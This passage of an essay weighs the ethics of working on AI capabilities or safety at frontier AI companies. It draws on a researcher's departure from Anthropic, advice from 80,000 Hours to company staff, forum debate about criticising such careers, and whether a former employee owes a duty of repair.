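Leaving and signing also put different kinds of pressure on a company. When Coxon left, Anthropic lost one researcher, and newspapers covered his reasons for a while. More than a thousand current employees are harder to dismiss as people with a grudge, and they can keep pressing. However, giving up a well-paid job is better evidence of sincerity than signing a letter, which takes little courage when the chief executive has signed it too. Someone could object from inside for a fixed period, then leave publicly if nothing changed. This seems reasonable for a safety researcher, but a pretraining researcher would be adding to the danger while she waited.

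### What 80,000 Hours told AI company staff

On 22 October, 80,000 Hours (2026) published a post in which Wiblin asked the staff of AI companies to reconsider whether their current project was their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help, or to "stop it blowing up in our face". If it wasn't, he said, they should "move immediately".

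This test is hard to pass, since few people are working on the best project open to them. But it measures how much good someone does. A safety researcher could fail it because her work was useful but not urgent enough. A pretraining researcher would fail it too, but the more serious complaint about her is that she is speeding up what Wiblin wants to delay.

On 3 November Wiblin asked staff to object "loudly and clearly", and sometimes to quit and speak out in public. He urged Anthropic's employees to oppose a draft federal law that the company had been circulating privately. The draft would let the federal government stop a company from training a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally took the case to a single court in Washington and proved that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. Any order to stop training would lapse after 45 days. The draft would also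 bar states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans.

Wiblin understands why Anthropic doesn't want to give the Trump administration broad powers over AI, since some officials have been very hostile to the company. But he thinks the states should keep the power to act if the administration doesn't have it. After heavy criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about the states, but the new version apparently still won't let them halt training. Wiblin thinks staff could win further changes if they kept up the pressure.

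He also describes how OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers in meetings held at the same hour, giving each a different reason that Wiblin thought weak. The company later said there had been a more serious breach of trust but wouldn't say exactly what, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the firings seemed to have begun with an investigation into leaks. Outsiders can't judge from this whether the dismissals were fair. But if employees come to think they'll be fired for objecting, fewer will object, and those who stay silent can't justify staying at the company by pointing to their influence there.

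### Whether to criticise people who take these jobs

Eevee had asked effective altruists not to criticise other people's career choices unless those people wanted advice. Eevee meant people who work on safety at large AI companies, though many readers at first thought the request also covered people who make the models more capable. Eevee pointed out that outsiders seldom know why someone took a job, that people resent unsolicited advice, and that nobody knows which approach to AI safety will succeed.

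Most of the replies were unsympathetic. A reader called levin objected that the first two reasons would equally protect someone who advertises cigarettes. Larks would tell a friend not to drive drunk even if the friend hadn't asked. Habryka knew of no career as harmful as working directly on the most advanced AI capabilities, and thought that people's careers should affect their standing among effective altruists. He was less severe about safety staff, but warned that a company can easily label a job "AI safety" when it mainly brings the company more money.

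Other critics blame the advisers. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that even safety research at these companies does more harm than good. It also complains that 80,000 Hours advertised jobs there, including some in IT support, to readers who often didn't know the objections. If the jobs are harmful, it seems fairer to criticise an organisation that recommends them to thousands of people than a graduate who trusted its advice.

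Telling someone that her work is dangerous is different from blaming her for it. Blame is fitting only if she has broken a duty, so it makes sense to raise the objection first and hear her answer. She may have a good one, or may sincerely have misjudged a difficult question. Another reader, Søren Elverlin, recalled meeting an Anthropic capabilities developer at a party who put the chance of doom at 50 percent but didn't seem to have thought much about safety. If that is accurate, the developer had a much worse excuse than a colleague who had examined the danger carefully and concluded it was tiny.

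### Whether leaving is enough

If it was wrong for Coxon to keep training models, he ended that wrong by leaving. He could now teach mathematics and never think about AI again without adding to the danger. Whether he must also work in AI safety depends partly on beneficence, and he can offer many of the same excuses as the engineer for not doing so.

Under Cullity's aggregative approach, a person's past sacrifices affect how much more morality can require, but Coxon's lost salary may not count as a sacrifice. If the job was wrong, he only gave up pay that he shouldn't have been earning that way, like a thief who stops stealing. If it was permissible, he made a large sacrifice for the sake of strangers, and has a better excuse than most people for doing nothing further.

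He might also have a duty of repair, separate from beneficence, because of the three years he spent on pretraining. Someone who carelessly helped to start a fire has to do more to put it out than a passer-by does, and wanting to work on a novel instead is a poor excuse. How much a former researcher owes would depend on how much his work increased the danger and how much he knew at the time. Donating the money he earned from it or spending a year or two on AI safety work might be enough, but it is hard to see why one researcher among many would owe the rest of his career.

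A former employee also knows things that outsiders don't. If he knows of a serious danger that a company is hiding, he probably has to warn someone who can act on it, since that is much less demanding than changing careers. Coxon has already told the public what he heard senior colleagues say in private. Wiblin would like more people to work full-time on holding AI companies to account, and former staff would be well suited to it. If a former pretraining researcher instead took a safety job at another AI company, he would again have to consider whether he was helping it release its models sooner.
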